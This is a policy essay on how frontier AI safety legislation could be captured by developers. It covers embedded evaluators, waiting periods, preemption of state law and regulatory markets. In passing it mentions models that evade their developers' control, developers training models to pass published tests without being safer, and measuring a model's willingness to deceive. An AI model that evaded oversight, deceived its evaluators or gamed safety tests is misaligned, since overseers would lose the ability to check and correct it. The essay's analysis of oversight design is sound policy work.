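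The parts of a draft that a sponsor specifies in most detail can also indicate its priorities. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the federal framework OpenAI proposed in June specified the override of state law far more fully than the methods of measurement, the thresholds or the institutions that would assess models. This suggests that the override mattered most to OpenAI. But if OpenAI had designed those institutions in detail, critics could have accused it of choosing who would assess its own models.

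### Embedded evaluators

Amodei's plan for evaluators inside AI companies is already partly in operation. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that six METR researchers have had access similar to an employee's at Anthropic since mid-October. The attack on Hugging Face is a good reason to put inspectors inside. It began in an internal test, so an annual audit or a test of finished products, though less intrusive, could easily have come too late.

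People dispute how independent METR is and how complete its access is, but a law could use other evaluators. The bigger uncertainty is how legislators would have evaluators chosen and paid, and what powers they would give them. Anthropic has made more than one suggestion about this.

According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic's June framework would require developers to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them. A system for rating and assigning evaluators would prevent "evaluator shopping", in which a company picks the most lenient one. In October Anthropic showed lawmakers a draft bill. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* says that evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and that developers could pay them if the payment did not depend on the outcome. But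 an evaluator paid regardless of the outcome may still worry about being hired again, so the payment condition would achieve little unless someone other than the developer assigned the evaluator.

The draft also limits what the government could do after a bad report. Evaluators who found an imminent danger would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, which could ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. No other department or official could suspend it. The danger would have to threaten more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control.

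A right of appeal gives a developer about as much protection against an arbitrary decision as it could want. It might protect the public too little, since a judge might have decided that even the attack on Hugging Face fell short of the threshold. The right can therefore look like a check on the regulator while mainly protecting the sponsor.

The part of the draft that most clearly favours Anthropic is its override of state law. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that the override would cover some laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei had said that such an override should be "surgical" and leave states free to act on matters such as child safety. Anthropic might support the bill without the override, since it supported California's SB 53 when it had no federal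 override to gain. Congress could find out by proposing a version that leaves state law alone.

### The waiting period

The proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would hurt Anthropic, since it would hold back the leading developers most. The idea also has support among employees. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes an open letter in which more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government to support work on tools for pacing. Like chief executives, though, employees may own shares in their companies.

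The evidence behind the proposal is harder to check. Another group would need access like METR's to repeat its measurement of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress. It is also unclear how much safer a 60-day wait would be than Anthropic's current 14 days. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that some safety experts think the plan would not stop the most dangerous advances, and that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban superintelligent AI permanently.

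A loosely drafted legal waiting period might do almost nothing. If the law exempted safety work, as Freedom Bunker says Anthropic's own rule does, a developer could claim the exemption for a lot of ordinary research, because general progress can easily pass for progress in safety. A developer that trained one model continuously might say it had never finished a new one. Because the waiting period would apply to research inside the company, nobody outside could tell whether a developer was obeying it, so enforcing it would probably require embedded evaluators or something like them.

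A less restrictive version would end the wait once independent evaluators had completed a fixed set of checks, or after 90 days at the latest. Developers would then have a reason to cooperate, although evaluators would come under pressure to hurry. The AI Futures Project instead defines pacing as controlling when developers build models above a specified level of capability. That would avoid holding back a model barely better than the last, but it would require a reliable test of capability.

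For both proposals, a few choices in the text of the law would make a large difference.

| Choice | Harder to capture | Easier to capture |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the evaluator? | An agency assigns one from a register | The developer hires one and can replace it |
| When does the wait begin? | When a model reaches a defined capability | When the developer says the model is finished |
| What counts as safety work? | Evaluators check the exempt projects | The developer decides |
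| Who can extend the wait? | An agency that publishes its reasons and treats similar models alike | An agency that decides case by case in private |
| How long does the power last? | Congress must review it after a fixed term | It has no end date |

These choices also have drawbacks. For example, an agency that had to publish its reasons for extending a wait might reveal a weakness that an attacker could use.

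Congress may adopt none of Anthropic's wording. The FRONTIER Act, introduced by Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models, and Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have drafted a separate bill. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects legislation to have a better chance when Democrats take control of both houses in January, though the White House may resist.

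### Safeguards and their weaknesses

Thomas Metcalf, who thinks AI safety has enormous potential for capture, also criticises the remedies others have proposed. A remedy usually gives somebody a new power, and companies then have a reason to influence whoever holds it. A remedy can still be worth having if the holder is difficult or expensive to influence.

#### Who employs the experts?

Guha and colleagues judged that no federal agency was well placed or had the resources to audit AI systems, and that the independence of outside auditors was notoriously hard to guarantee. The missing resources include skilled staff. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, says nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector and private owners hold almost 80% of the world's AI computing power. Researchers outside companies often depend on them for computing power, which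 affects the questions they study.

A government could pay for its own experts and computers. But it would have to compete with the salaries that AI companies offer, and a legislature can cut an agency's budget when the industry complains. A fee on developers would provide steadier funding, although an agency that depends on such fees may become reluctant to shrink the industry that pays them.

It also helps if companies can't choose their inspectors. The best evidence comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Esther Duflo and colleagues published in 2013. Industrial plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. For about half of the 473 plants in the experiment, auditors were assigned at random, paid from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard,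 and the plants polluted less.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most. Chimney smoke is also easier to measure a second time than a model's willingness to deceive. Random assignment needs a reasonable number of competent evaluators, because if only two organisations can assess a frontier model, a developer can stay on good terms with both.

Dividing responsibility among several regulators can make each one less valuable to capture. Moss and Carpenter describe an economic model in which this raises the cost of secret deals. They doubt it would help in very complex industries, because splitting a government's few experts among three agencies may make each agency depend more on the companies. They also mention officials assigned to argue against their own agency's view and advocates for consumers. An AI agency could adopt either at modest cost, but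 it could easily ignore a devil's advocate if nobody had to respond to the objections.

#### Standards, agreements and lawsuits

Published standards let a newcomer see what it must do, as the FCC's registration rules for telephones did. AI standards are harder to write because engineers don't yet agree on how to measure many of the dangers. Developers can also train a model to do well on a published test without making it safer. If regulators keep some tests secret to prevent this, newcomers know less about what they must achieve.

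Some safety measures require competitors to cooperate, for example by sharing warnings about an attack. A narrow antitrust permission can allow this without letting companies agree on prices or release dates. In August 2020 the US Federal Emergency Management Agency used the Defense Production Act to let companies coordinate pandemic supplies. Antitrust officials had to find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would reasonably serve the purpose, government staff had to attend the companies' meetings, and the agreement expired after five years. The same conditions would suit an AI safety agreement, but an official attending a meeting might not recognise when a technical discussion had turned into a plan to delay a rival's product.

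Liability law lets victims sue even if the regulator has been captured. For the largest disasters, though, Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* points out that insurance, bonds and compensation funds all depend on someone being able to pay for the harm afterwards. Congress faced a smaller version of this problem with nuclear power. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required reactor operators to carry insurance and added public money, but it limited total liability for an accident to $560 million. This made compensation more dependable for victims while giving the industry protection it could not have bought. A similar provision could easily become the part of an AI safety bill that companies most wanted.

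#### Competing regulators

In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) propose that governments create a market in regulation. A legislature would set a target, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions at banks that use AI. Private regulators would apply for licences by showing that their methods meet the target, and every bank would have to hire a licensed regulator. The regulator might write rules, inspect the bank or build software that continuously samples its transactions. The government would audit the regulators and could withdraw their licences.

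In Hadfield and Clark's scheme, elected governments would choose the goals and private regulators would compete to find the best way of reaching them. This is meant to solve two problems. Officials struggle to turn general goals into technical rules for AI, so governments often leave the details to industry bodies. Those bodies then make decisions about values that Hadfield and Clark think should be made by people accountable to voters. A private regulator could also work in many countries, with a licence from each.

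Jack Clark, who proposed regulatory markets with Gillian Hadfield, co-founded Anthropic, a company that such a market would regulate. However, they first published the idea in 2019, before Anthropic existed. They also say that regulatory markets will not work in all circumstances.

When companies can choose their regulator, they may choose the most lenient one. Carpenter and Moss describe American banks doing this by changing their legal form. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which depended on fees from the institutions it supervised. Congress abolished the office after the financial crisis. Licensing regulators is supposed to prevent this, because a lenient regulator would miss the government's target and lose its right to operate.

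That protection works only if the government can measure the result. It can count fraudulent transactions every month, but not catastrophes that nearly happened. Suppose a careful private regulator reduces the annual chance of a disaster among its clients to 0.1%, while a careless one leaves it at 2%. The careless regulator would still have about a 90% chance of going five years without a disaster, and the careful one's record would then look no better. For dangers of this kind, the government would have to judge the regulators' methods, and it would need many of the technical experts that the market was supposed to make unnecessary.
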